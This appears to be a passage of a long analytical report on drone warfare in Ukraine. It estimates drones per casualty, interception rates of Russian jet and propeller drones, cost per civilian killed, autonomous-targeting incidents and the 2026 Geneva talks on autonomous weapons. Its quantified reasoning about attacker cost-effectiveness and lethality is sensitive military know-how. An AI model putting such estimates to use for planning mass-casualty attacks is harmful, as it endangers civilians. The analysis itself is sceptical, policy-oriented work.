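The ministry counts the dead and the seriously wounded together, so the number of drones per death depends on how many of the 302,000 died. Figures on this are scarce, but Euromaidan Press reported one batch of 23,441 hits in which drones struck 8,473 soldiers and killed 4,868 (57%). In many earlier wars, about one casualty in four died. The ministry's count leaves out light wounds, which raises the share of deaths, and drones also make it dangerous to evacuate the wounded. But 57% may be too high, because someone has to judge from video whether a soldier is dead,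 and units earn credit for their results.

| Share of the 302,000 who died | Deaths by 25 October | FPV drones built per death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 57% | about 173,000 | 38–42 |
| 25% | about 75,000 | 87–98 |

Roughly 40 to 100 drones per death is more than ten times the two that Aguirre assumed for a surprise attack, and at least ten times the four implied by Choussat's loss rate. Most of the difference comes from drones that never flew or that struck something else. If an expert crew needs only 2.3 launches per casualty, that would be four to nine launches per death, much closer to the earlier guesses.

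The war's death toll has stayed well below the lowest of the four levels of harm. Even assuming the higher share, the most productive drone force in history would need more than four and a half years at the 2026 rate to kill a million people, all of them soldiers on one front.

### Reasons the ratio may be too high

Some features of the war raise the number of drones per casualty above what an attacker would need elsewhere.

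- Drones hit vehicles, equipment and other drones about five times as often as they hit soldiers.
- A large share of production was in storage or broken, or went to training.
- Jajcay found that most of his team's sorties went against targets that another weapon had already struck, so many of those drones added little.
- The ministry leaves out light wounds, and it misses any casualty that no camera recorded.

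The soldiers are also unusually hard to hit. The British defence institute RUSI considers Russia's anti-drone defences the most formidable in the world, according to Unmanned Airspace's *RUSI: NATO should prioritise rapid expansion of C-UAS capabilities*. Russian vehicles and positions have nets, extra armour and short-range jammers, and infantry learn to shoot at drones as a central part of their brief training. People in a city have none of these protections. Jamming alone brought down 31% of Jajcay's sorties, so without it his team's hit rate would have risen from 43% to at most 74%, less than double. The larger gain from attacking civilians would come from crowds and surprise, at least in a first attack.

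### Reasons it may be too low

Other features make the war an easy setting for drones, so the same ratio would underestimate the number needed in other places.

The figure of 22 to 24 drones per casualty counts only FPV drones, although the casualties include soldiers hit by bombers and other types. It also leaves out the reconnaissance drones that find the targets. The Unmanned Systems Forces flew 274,850 reconnaissance missions in the autumn, about 63 for every 100 strike missions, and commanders watch the results on screens that show who is moving and where. Attackers in a place without this network would have to find people some other way.

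Distance matters even more. The average hit by the Unmanned Systems Forces was 3.55 kilometres deep, and two sectors of the front accounted for 66% of the casualties they caused. Russia keeps sending men into this narrow belt, so the drones hardly have to search for them. Most attacks still need a trained pilot within range. Pilots wait nearby with a steady supply of drones and run little risk, since 82 members of the Unmanned Systems Forces were killed in three months.

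Exaggerated casualty counts would also raise the ratio. If a fifth of the casualties the ministry counted were duplicates or mistakes, the ratio would be 27 to 30 drones built per casualty instead of 22 to 24.

RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'* warns more broadly against treating large numbers of drones as decisive, arguing that Ukraine was still slowly losing ground despite leading the world in military drones. That judgement is now partly out of date. By the spring of 2026 the Russian advance had largely stalled, and The Kyiv Independent gives Ukraine's better use of drones as a main reason, though stopping an army from moving is a much smaller achievement than destroying it.

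By late October Ukraine had built more than five FPV drones for every member of the Russian armed forces, which Világgazdaság puts at 1.3 million people. In Turchin's simplest model one drone per person is enough, so fewer than a fifth of those drones would have killed the entire force. The ministry's count of dead and seriously wounded equals 23% of the force, and Russia has replaced many of those men. Most Russian soldiers are out of range of FPV drones most of the time, as most of a population spread over a continent would be.

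## Russia's long-range drone raids of 2026: distance and interception

Long-range attack drones can reach people whom FPV drones cannot. Russia sends thousands of them a month at Ukrainian cities, many of which are hundreds of kilometres behind the front. Ukraine publishes how many it stops, so these raids provide an estimate of s, the share of drones that survive faults and defences. They also show how far current drones can fly, which limits r, the share that an attacker can bring near people.

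### From propellers to jets

In the spring of 2026 Ukraine seemed to be defeating these drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), an analysis for the Ukrainian data-journalism site Texty, describes a race between Russia's growing drone factory in Tatarstan and Ukraine's new interceptor drones, which chase and destroy other drones in the air. Interceptor crews flew nearly 55% more sorties in March than in February, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types.

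Russia launched 2,500 long-range drones in the week of 11 to 17 May. Of these, 1,567 came in the raid of 13–14 May, which was still Russia's largest as of mid-November, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia* (2026). Launches then fell noticeably.

Russia then began launching drones with jet engines instead of propellers, about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. Ukraine's interception rate fell because the jets fly much faster than the aircraft Ukraine had built its interceptors to catch. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for not anticipating this.

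By October the jets were probably in the majority. UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) reports the General Staff's count of 6,473 Shahed-type drones launched that month and 4,859 stopped, or 75%. The rate was 89% for conventional drones and 66% for jets. If x is the share of jets, the three rates fit together only if:

0.89 × (1 − x) + 0.66 × x = 0.75, so x ≈ 0.61

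That makes roughly 3,900 jet drones in one month. About 1,600 drones, jet and conventional combined, got through. If Russia had launched the same total number of drones and all had been conventional, about 700 would have got through.

Ukraine's interception rate has since partly recovered. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* covers one week in late November, and its figures include decoys.

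| | October 2026 | 22–28 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drones launched | 6,473 | more than 1,900, with decoys |
| Share that were jets | about 61% | nearly 60% |
| Stopped, all types | 75% | 83% |
| Stopped, jets | 66% | 77% |
| Stopped, other types | 89% | 91%, with decoys |

The share of jets that got through fell by about a third, from 34% to 23%. But one week is a short period, and the following night Ukraine stopped only 101 of 140 drones (72%), most of them jets. These are also Ukraine's own figures, and it has an interest in reporting high interception rates. They roughly match the damage it admits. On the night of 2 November, for example, it claimed to have stopped 154 of 193 drones, leaving 39, and reported strikes at 26 locations.

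### Drones launched for each civilian death

The United Nations counts civilian deaths independently of both armies. Long-range weapons killed at least 177 civilians in October, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026). That was up from 60 in February, according to OHCHR's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — February 2026* (2026), but below the peak of 183 in July. Russia launched about 37 drones in October for each civilian killed by long-range weapons.

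The true ratio is almost certainly higher, because the UN counts missiles and drones in one category. Four large raids suggest how many of the deaths missiles caused. The September 2025 figures come from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (2025), the June figures from Interfax-Ukraine's *Civilian casualty figures in 2026 are approximately 20% higher* (2026), and the July figures from Interfax-Ukraine's *UN mission reports highest monthly number of civilian deaths and injuries* (2026).

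| Raid | Drones | Missiles | Civilians killed | Drones per death | Missiles per death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6–7 September 2025 | 810 | 13 | at least 5 | 162 | 2.6 |
| 13–14 May 2026 | 1,567 | 56 | 24 (Kyiv only) | 65 | 2.3 |
| 1–2 June 2026 | 656 | 73 | at least 22 | 30 | 3.3 |
| 2 July 2026 | almost 500 | 74 | at least 30 | 17 | 2.5 |

Across the four raids, the number of drones per death varies almost tenfold, while the number of missiles per death hardly changes. This suggests that missiles caused most of the deaths, though four raids are too few to prove it. Ballistic missiles carry far more explosive than drones, and Ukraine intercepted only 29 of the 195 that Russia launched in July, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian civilians suffer highest casualties in July 2026* (2026). In the June raid, 33 missiles and 33 drones hit something, although Russia had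 launched nine times as many drones as missiles. If missiles caused three quarters of October's 177 deaths, Russia launched about 150 drones for each death that drones caused.

The UN counts only deaths it has verified, so the real toll is probably larger, and it does not count soldiers killed in the raids. Both omissions inflate the ratio of drones to deaths. Even if twice as many civilians had died, the ratio for drones alone would probably still be well above the four drones per death implied by Choussat's loss rate.

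Ukraine's raids on Russia offer a rough comparison. In some months since March, Ukraine has sent more long-range drones than Russia. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) cites Russian defence ministry claims that 19,000 were shot down in October. Russian authorities reported 59 civilians killed that month in Russia and another 90 in Russian-occupied Ukraine. Even if long-range drones caused all of those deaths, about 130 drones were shot down for each person killed. Neither the drone count nor the death counts have been independently confirmed.

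### What the raids are aimed at

Russia aims much of the campaign at the power grid, so none of these ratios measures an attempt to kill as many people as possible. On 30 August Russia's defence ministry announced preparations for "massive strikes" on Ukrainian energy facilities, as Interfax-Ukraine's *UN: civilian casualty toll in Ukraine remains at record high* (2026) reports, and an attack in mid-October temporarily left 600,000 people in Kyiv without electricity. The previous winter, Russia attacked electricity facilities at least 423 times, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *UN records rise in civilian casualties from Russian infrastructure strikes* (2026). The UN also recorded at least 32 attacks on retail, food and logistics companies in August, according to UNN's *How many civilians in Ukraine were killed due to Russia’s aggression* (2026).

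The raids do harm homes, however. In one week of July, Russia attacked residential sites more often than any other type of civilian site, according to the *Ukraine war situation update* (2026) from ACLED, a research group that maps political violence. That count covers all weapons, including shelling near the front, so it doesn't show where long-range drones were heading. The UN's count leaves out people who die later because a blackout cut off their heating or medical care, and nobody has a good figure for those deaths.

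Germany's flying bomb campaign of 1944 did target a city. Germany launched about 10,000 V-1s, pilotless jet aircraft carrying some 850 kilograms of explosive, mostly at London. Around 2,400 reached the city, and the V-1s killed about 6,200 people. That is roughly 1.6 launches per death, or 2.5 deaths for each V-1 that arrived, although Londoners had years of practice in sheltering.

The October raids killed at most 0.11 civilians for each drone that got through. An attacker who wanted to kill civilians could kill more per drone, perhaps many more in the first hour, when people are still in the streets. But 2.5 deaths per arriving drone is probably too high for a long campaign, since the V-1 carried more than ten times the explosive of most present long-range drones. If three quarters of the drones were stopped, as in October, killing a million people at that rate would take 1.6 million launches.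 Russia ordered just over 100,000 long-range drones in 2026, so that is about 16 years of orders.

### Why small drones cannot reach most people

Russia can make several million FPV drones a year, at least 50 times as many as its long-range drones. Yet short-range drones killed 68 civilians in Ukraine in October, fewer than half as many as long-range weapons did, and those deaths were near the front. This is partly because most FPV drones are meant to hit soldiers, and partly because they can't fly far, mainly because they carry too little energy.

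A small drone with rotors stays in the air only as long as its motors push air downwards, and its battery has to supply the power the whole time. For rotors of a given size, flight time depends on weight as follows:

flight time ∝ b / (w + b)^1.5

Here b is the weight of the battery and w is the weight of everything else, including the payload. A bigger battery stores more energy, but the motors then have to lift it. If the battery already weighs as much as the rest of the drone, doubling its size lengthens the flight by only about 9%. Once it weighs twice as much as the rest, making it any bigger shortens the flight. Explosives use up weight that could go to the battery, so a small drone has to carry less to fly farther. This problem is even harder for insect-sized machines.

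Long-range drones fly farther than battery-powered rotor drones because they burn fuel and have wings. A kilogram of petrol holds almost 50 times as much energy as a kilogram of good lithium battery, and still delivers about ten times as much after the losses in a small engine. Wings also need much less power than rotors to hold up the same weight. Business Standard's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026) reports that a recent Ukrainian drone strike hit a refinery in Omsk, about 2,500 kilometres from the border. At the cruising speed given in the article, 150 kilometres an hour, that flight would take almost 17 hours. The drones carry a payload of about 50 kilograms.

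The area a drone can reach grows with the square of its range. A drone with a range of 20 kilometres can reach about 1,260 square kilometres, so covering all of Ukraine, about 600,000 square kilometres, would take at least 480 launch points. A drone with a range of 2,500 kilometres could reach the whole country from a single launch point.

Weather cuts the range further. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour into a 40-kilometre-an-hour wind moves over the ground at only 20, so it covers a third of its normal distance. Cold drains batteries, ice forms on rotors, and fog hides targets from cameras. An army can wait a day for the wind to drop, but a surprise attack on several continents would need good weather on all of them at once.

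A larger vehicle could carry small drones most of the way, as Turchin proposed, but this would bring back the problems that small drones avoid. A long-range drone that lifts 50 kilograms could carry about 25 small drones of 2 kilograms each, and a defender who shot it down would stop all 25. Delivering 4 million small drones, enough to kill a million people if each death took four drones, would require 160,000 such carriers if none were lost, or 640,000 at October's interception rate. Carriers on the ground or at sea can hold more, but they take time to get into position. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service brought 117 small drones close to several Russian air bases after about a year and a half of preparation. Delivering 4 million drones this way would require about 34,000 operations of that size, all undetected.

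### Whether defence is getting cheaper

Until recently, the usual complaint about air defence was its price. A Patriot missile costs around 4 million dollars, while published estimates for a propeller-driven Shahed drone are mostly between 20,000 and 50,000 dollars. A defender who fired Patriots at Shaheds would go bankrupt long before the attacker. Interceptor drones, which sell for a few thousand dollars, have reversed this for slow targets. If stopping one Shahed takes three interceptors at 3,000 dollars each, the defender spends 9,000 dollars to destroy something worth at least twice that.

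The jets have won back some of that advantage for the attacker. At October's rates Russia had to launch about nine conventional drones for each one that got through, but only about three jets:

1 / (1 − 0.89) ≈ 9.1 and 1 / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 2.9

Jet drones were therefore the better buy as long as one cost less than 3.1 times as much as a conventional drone. At the late-November rates, the break-even price fell to about 2.5 times that of a conventional drone, though this figure is less certain because the conventional rate then included decoys. If Ukraine's new interceptors keep improving, Russia will have to pay for a still faster drone or accept higher losses.

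Besides paying for each shot, defenders need radar, crews and interceptors near every place an attacker might choose, which is harder in a large country such as Russia. Thomas Withington of RUSI told the Associated Press that Russia's air defences, like many others around the world, are not necessarily designed to protect the whole country, and that as a rule of thumb about 10% of drones get through and hit their targets. Ukraine's defences let through a similar share of conventional drones. Even if that share stays constant, the number of hits grows in proportion to the number of drones launched. On 16 November, Russia claimed to have shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones overnight. If 10% of the drones launched got through, there would have been about 150 hits.

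An interceptor that costs several thousand dollars is too expensive to use against a $500 FPV drone, so armies rely on jammers, nets and shotguns, none of which a city has in quantity. But cheap interceptors already work well against a carrier the size of a Shahed. An attacker who wants both long range and low price therefore loses much of the cost advantage before reaching the target.

So far neither attackers nor defenders have kept a lead for long. Scharre expected in 2017 that defences would appear, Russell doubted that they would keep up, and events between May and November 2026 would have supported each of them for a few months. Attacking a defended country over long distances now looks expensive for the number of people it kills. At 20,000 dollars per drone and 37 drones per death, Russia's October raids cost about 740,000 dollars for each civilian killed, compared with the 400 dollars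 in Aguirre's estimate. A campaign as deadly as the V-1s, with October's losses, would cost about 32,000 dollars per death. At that rate, killing a million people would cost 32 billion dollars, which a large state could afford, and killing 10 million would cost 320 billion, which would strain any state except perhaps the United States and China. Killing half of humanity would cost 133 trillion dollars, more than the world produces in a year.

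### How many defenders a swarm would take

All of these rates come from raids of at most about 1,600 drones, and a larger share of drones might get through in a much larger attack. Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) studied a related question with computer simulations in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*. In one scenario, a swarm flies at a single valuable target, and a defending swarm takes off from that target to meet it. Drones on both sides carry weapons, and at each moment the program decides at random which drones survive, with odds that depend on distance and rate of fire. The measure of success is the average chance that an attacking drone survives.

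In the simulations, no fixed ratio of defenders to attackers is always enough. The number of defenders needed depends on how the two sides' weapons compare in range and rate of fire, and it follows a fairly simple formula that would be hard to guess beforehand. The boundary between success and failure can also be sharp, so adding defenders may make little difference until there are almost enough, and a defence that works well against one size of swarm may fail against a somewhat larger one.

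Clark and colleagues point out that their formulas describe the model, and that testing them on real drones is a separate task. The model also differs from the war in Ukraine, where Shaheds usually fly at fixed targets without shooting back, people guide most interceptors, and Ukraine has to defend thousands of places instead of one. Having to spread out makes the defenders' task harder, but facing drones that don't shoot back makes it easier.

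The possibility that air defences would suddenly collapse is a good reason not to assume a 75% or 90% interception rate for an attack a hundred times larger. At worst, a defence that had stopped 75% of drones would stop none, and four times as many would arrive. At 2.5 deaths per arrival, killing a million people would then take 400,000 long-range drones instead of 1.6 million. Russia would need about four years to build 400,000 at the 2026 rate, and could use none of them in the war.

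## Drones that chose their own targets, and the rules discussed in Geneva

Distance, air defences and the supply of pilots limit how many drones reach people. Autonomous drones would not need pilots, so the size of an attack would depend on how many drones factories had built and how many the attacker could bring within range.

### Pilots and factories

Ukraine builds about two FPV drones for every mission its crews fly. This suggests that an army can own far more drones than it can use at once, though it doesn't prove a shortage of pilots.

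At Aguirre's rate of two drones per death, killing a million people would take 2 million drones. The table shows how many people would be needed to control them if they all flew at once. The second row uses a Ukrainian air-defence system in development. RBC-Ukraine reports that two people would run 64 interceptor drones with it. The third row uses a claim on Chinese state television in January 2026 that one soldier controlled more than 200 drones. Nobody has independently verified this claim, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

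| Arrangement | Drones per person | People needed for 2 million drones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pilot for each FPV drone | 1 | 2 million |
| Ukrainian interceptor system | 32 | 62,500 |
| Chinese demonstration, as claimed | more than 200 | fewer than 10,000 |

These figures exclude the people who would move, prepare and launch the drones. The interceptors attack aircraft, not people, and a person gives the final command. Still, the number of controllers could fall by a factor of 30 or more before drones become fully autonomous.

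The number of pilots limits the speed of an attack more than its eventual size. A thousand pilots who each flew 20 drones a day could launch 2 million in 100 days. By then people would have taken shelter or fled, and each death would take far more than two drones. Autonomy therefore matters most for a surprise attack, in which all the drones have to arrive before anyone can react.

An autonomous drone also needs no radio link, so jamming the link can't stop it. In the calculation set out earlier, autonomy raises the number of usable drones (N) and the share that survive defences (s). It does little to raise the share that the attacker can bring near people (r), because software doesn't add range.

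### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that Ukraine had tested fully autonomous drones on Russian soldiers about two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes to a stretch of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to a mode called "Terminator", in which software searched the area and attacked whatever it recognised as a target. Nobody had a link to the drones or could see their video, he said in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

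The evidence for this is thin. According to the Ukrainian news site Glavnoe, a military unit ran the test and Kokhanovskyy was not there. No video of the attack exists, and the piloted drones arrived after it was over. They could show bodies and a wrecked truck but not what had hit them. Artillery and other drones were also killing people on that front. Reports also place the test during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, but the best-known one near Bakhmut was in 2023, three years before the disclosure and a year earlier than Kokhanovskyy's account implies. He may have meant a smaller attack in 2024, or his date may be off by a year.

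He also has a commercial interest, because his current company is developing the interceptor system in the table and he would like Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) adds "if true" to its account. But he is less likely to have invented the story outright, because he was describing something that the defence ministry's rules now forbid, at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy had organised. Another Ukrainian officer at the event, who had no part in the test, said only that his own unit always keeps an operator in control.

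If the account is right, the drones did no better than piloted ones. Ten drones hit three known targets, a hit rate of 30% if each target took one drone. Ukrainian sources give a rate of 20 to 50% for piloted drones. Kokhanovskyy's claim that "everything will be dead" in the chosen area cannot be checked, because nobody counted the soldiers who survived there.

A 2021 United Nations report suggested that a Turkish-made quadcopter might have attacked autonomously in Libya at an earlier date, but the Ukrainian news site Glavcom points out that nobody confirmed any deaths. The Bakhmut test is the first case that someone on the launching side has publicly described as a success.

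### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

There is much more evidence for the second event. On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian aircraft flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. One failed to clear an apartment building, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering below, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

A New York Times investigation published on 24 August drew on Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out their reasons for thinking that no pilot was involved. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals, and the group sent out no radio signals in flight. Investigators found small commercial Nvidia computers in the wreckage. The data was not encrypted, so they could read the terrain images the drone used to navigate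 and the code listing the kinds of object it was to attack. They concluded that operators had sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software then picked the exact target, probably the propane tanks.

The code is the most important part of this evidence, because the missing antenna rules out a remote pilot but not a drone flying to a fixed point on a map. Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the photographs were its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. This supports the account of the hardware but not of how Russia used it. Meduza notes that the newspaper showed wreckage from other drones, not the one that killed the three people, so readers have to rely on Ukrainian officials for that drone. Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose its target (Outlook India, 2026).

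In The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, calls this the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, but saying the drone "chose its own target" may overstate the software's role. People chose the petrol station, and the software only had to find a particular kind of object there. It did not choose the three victims, who died because the drone flew into a building. In the Bakhmut test, however, the software was reportedly looking for soldiers.

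The ratio of six drones to three deaths happens to match Aguirre's rate of two drones per death, but this is weak evidence for that rate, because attacks that kill people get reported and failed ones mostly don't. Russia had been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May without any other reported deaths, so the whole series of tests must have used more than two drones per death.

Ukraine has run similar tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tried an autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware describes a Ukrainian ban on the autonomous targeting of people, which would allow such tests, while Glavcom describes a broader ban on full autonomy in the final stage of any attack, which would forbid them. The government is discussing with defence companies whether to loosen the rule.

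### Software for the last few seconds

Most of the AI in this war does not choose targets. Both armies now routinely use last-mile autonomy, in which a person chooses the target and the drone guides itself over the final stretch. According to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), Ukrainian forces use more than 70 AI and machine-vision systems to attack targets, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies make drones with AI.

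Ukraine's defence ministry announced in September 2026 that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, as Censor.NET reports in *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. That increase is hard to interpret without a starting number, but the ministry's monthly totals limit how high that number could have been. All verified hits rose 2.4-fold between January and August, from 105,800 to 252,460. If the two counts follow the same rules, the share of hits that used AI guidance about quadrupled (10 / 2.4 ≈ 4.2). AI-guided hits in August can't have exceeded all hits that month, so there were at most about 25,000 in January, or 24% of January's total. The real share was probably much lower.

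Casualties, however, were almost the same in August as in January. AI guidance may have kept them from falling as Russian defences improved, but the lack of change also fits the earlier finding that Ukrainian drones were running short of soldiers to hit.

The ministry and Brave1 also tested systems from seven companies. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot kept both hands off the controls. Two hits in three attempts counted as a pass, and six of the seven companies passed. The bar was fairly low. A system with a true hit rate of p passes with probability:

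3p² − 2p³

Half of the systems with a 50% hit rate would pass. If all seven companies had the same hit rate, about 76% would be enough to expect six passes. That is much higher than the 43% success rate of sorties by Jajcay's team with piloted drones, though his figure includes losses to jamming and faults in combat.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, claims that its guidance module raises hit rates two to five times and adds 10 to 20% to the price of a drone. A fivefold gain is possible only for crews that hit no more than a fifth of the time. A team like Jajcay's, which hits 43% of the time, could improve by a factor of 2.3 at most. Even a doubling would cut the cost of each hit by at least 40%. That is a substantial saving for an attack meant to kill a million people, but it hardly matters for the higher levels of harm, which are out of reach by factors of hundreds or thousands.

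### What autonomous drones have not done

Neither event shows that drones can operate for long without supervision. The Bakhmut drones worked alone for minutes, while Turchin's scenario needs machines that keep going for days or years. In September, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that the technology cannot yet fully replace the operator. *93% of route without operator* describes what a Ukrainian regiment reported as its first autonomous supply run in combat, made by a ground vehicle. The vehicle drove most of a 20-kilometre route by itself, but another vehicle had scanned the route with lasers beforehand, and an operator had to take over for 1.4 kilometres. Flying is easier than driving because the air has fewer obstacles, but drones would be just as hard to recharge, rearm and repair, and nobody has demonstrated a force that does this without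 people.

Neither attack involved searching for scattered people. Near Bakhmut, the drones searched a small area that someone had picked because soldiers were there. The Zaporizhzhia drone looked for large tanks that don't move, at a known address. In thinly settled country, a drone would see very few people among many animals, rocks and shadows, so even a small error rate would waste many drones. Suppose, as an invented example, that software mistakes one in 200 other objects for a person. On a busy street with ten other objects for each person, the drones would make one false attack for every 20 real ones. In open country with 1,000 other objects for each person, they would make five false attacks for each real one. A one-way drone destroys itself on its first mistake, so the attacker would need about six drones for each real attack, before counting those that find nothing. Better software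 would make fewer mistakes, but the same problem would return where people are scarcer.

No one has shown thousands of armed drones coordinating, either. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer whose article on the talks is discussed below, calls the ten Bakhmut drones a swarm, but none of the reports describes them communicating with one another. The Zaporizhzhia group sent no radio signals, so it probably wasn't a swarm in Jackson's sense. Radio silence makes such drones hard to jam but also stops them from dividing up targets by radio, so an attacker would have to give up some of one advantage to get the other. As calculated earlier, a coordinated mass launch would hit about 1.6 times as many targets as an uncoordinated one, so the lack of coordination alone would not prevent a large massacre.

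The United States, which has the largest military budget, is spending its money on a different kind of autonomy. In June 2026 the US Air Force ordered two types of uncrewed jet into production, and it aims to have more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade at around 30 million dollars each. The jets are meant to fly with crewed fighters and take directions from the fighters' pilots. They are far too few and too expensive to be a weapon against whole populations.

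### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for twelve years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block a proposal, as they did at the 2021 review conference when most members wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Human Rights Watch blamed mainly Russia, the United States, India and Israel in *Killer Robots* (2021).

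In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on the elements of a possible agreement but left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The next review conference, which ran from 16 November until before dawn on the 21st, gave the group two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the members settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate".

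About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed opening treaty negotiations, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). China says weapons must remain under human control and supports negotiations within the convention. India prefers rules on how armies use these weapons to a blanket ban. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, a deadline the mandate would miss by about two years even if everything goes well.

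The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asks for much the same. The Bakhmut drones would clearly be illegal under these proposals. The Zaporizhzhia drone is a harder case because its software apparently looked for fuel tanks, not people, so it would be banned only if lawyers judged it unpredictable.

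Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that in October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations, Anews reports. The Assembly can act by majority vote, so supporters could take the talks there or start their own process, as states did for the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might discourage other states from buying them, but it would not bind the countries best able to build them by the million.

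### Limits on autonomy and limits on numbers

In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), Leon Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes the expert group's latest report, which deals with human control before and during the use of a weapon. He objects that control during use disappears once jamming cuts the link to the weapon, leaving only the choices people made before launch. He adds that the report puts no responsibility on the companies that build these systems. He mentions no cap on how many autonomous weapons a state may own, and none of the positions reported from the November conference includes one.

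The closest thing to a numerical limit is the idea of limiting an operation's duration, area and scale. In 2023 the expert group listed such limits among the ways to keep autonomous weapons lawful, and the Red Cross has recommended similar ones since 2021. A treaty that made them binding could restrict how many drones an army sends in one attack, but would not restrict how many it keeps in storage.

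Export controls don't fill the gap. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among 35 governments, reserves its strictest rules for systems that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, far more than any FPV drone can. A second arrangement, with 42 members, covers conventional arms and some civilian technology. According to Hindustan Times, neither covers autonomy software for small drones or the chips it runs on.

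A numerical limit such as Kallenborn's threshold of 1,000 drones would be hard to verify because, as he noted himself, inspectors cannot easily tell from the outside whether a drone is autonomous. Investigators learned what the Zaporizhzhia drone's software did only by reading it after the strike. A limit on all armed drones would avoid this problem, but countries at war would be very unlikely to accept one. Checks on companies, which Russell would model on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, might be more practical.

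A treaty on autonomy alone would still make mass killing harder. Massacring civilians is already illegal, so the treaty would mainly help by stopping a government that planned a massacre from openly developing, testing and training with autonomous weapons beforehand. But a state could legally keep millions of piloted drones under such a treaty and change their software later. It is uncertain whether that would work without large tests that other countries might notice, since the two known events involved only ten and about six drones.

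## The claim that one insect-sized drone per person could fit in a hangar

A billion of Turchin's 100-gram drones would weigh 100,000 tonnes, which is one reason an attack on everyone looks impractical. Insect-sized drones would each weigh about a hundredth as much. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write that one such deadly, autonomous drone per person could fit in a single large aircraft hangar. They conclude that someone could potentially build such a force "quickly and secretively".

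The claim appears in a list of dangers that could follow if AI greatly sped up technological progress, alongside new biological weapons and much larger nuclear arsenals. It is not about what anyone could do now.

### The sum

The calculation is in a footnote. MacAskill and Moorhouse put a drone the size of a large beetle in a box of 4 × 4 × 2 centimetres, give the box a volume of 16 cubic centimetres, and multiply by 10 billion to cover everyone alive. That makes 160,000 cubic metres, while the hangar they take as an example holds about 250,000. For the present population:

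16 cm³ × 8.3 billion ≈ 133,000 m³

The footnote gives 4 × 4 × 2 as 16, but it is 32. At 32 cubic centimetres each, 8.3 billion drones would take up about 266,000 cubic metres, slightly more than the hangar's volume. The error hardly matters, because a second hangar would be just as easy to find.

One insect-sized drone per person could fit in a hangar, but one bullet per person would take up less room, and by common estimates factories make more than 10 billion bullets a year. Nobody regards these bullets as a threat to the whole species, because someone has to carry each one to its victim and fire it. The hangar figure is alarming only if the drones could fly far enough, find people and kill them on their own.

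A hangar could hide the finished drones but not the industry that made them. Each drone would need at least a processor and a motion sensor, as a smartphone does, and phone makers sell about 1.2 billion phones a year. Building 8.3 billion drones would therefore take as many of these parts as about seven years of the world's phone production. An attacker who did not buy the parts would need to own the factories that make them, which would take up far more space than a hangar.

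### What the smallest flying robots can do

A bee carries its own fuel, senses and brain. Engineers have built robots of similar size that carry a power source, sensors or a computer, but not yet one that carries all three.

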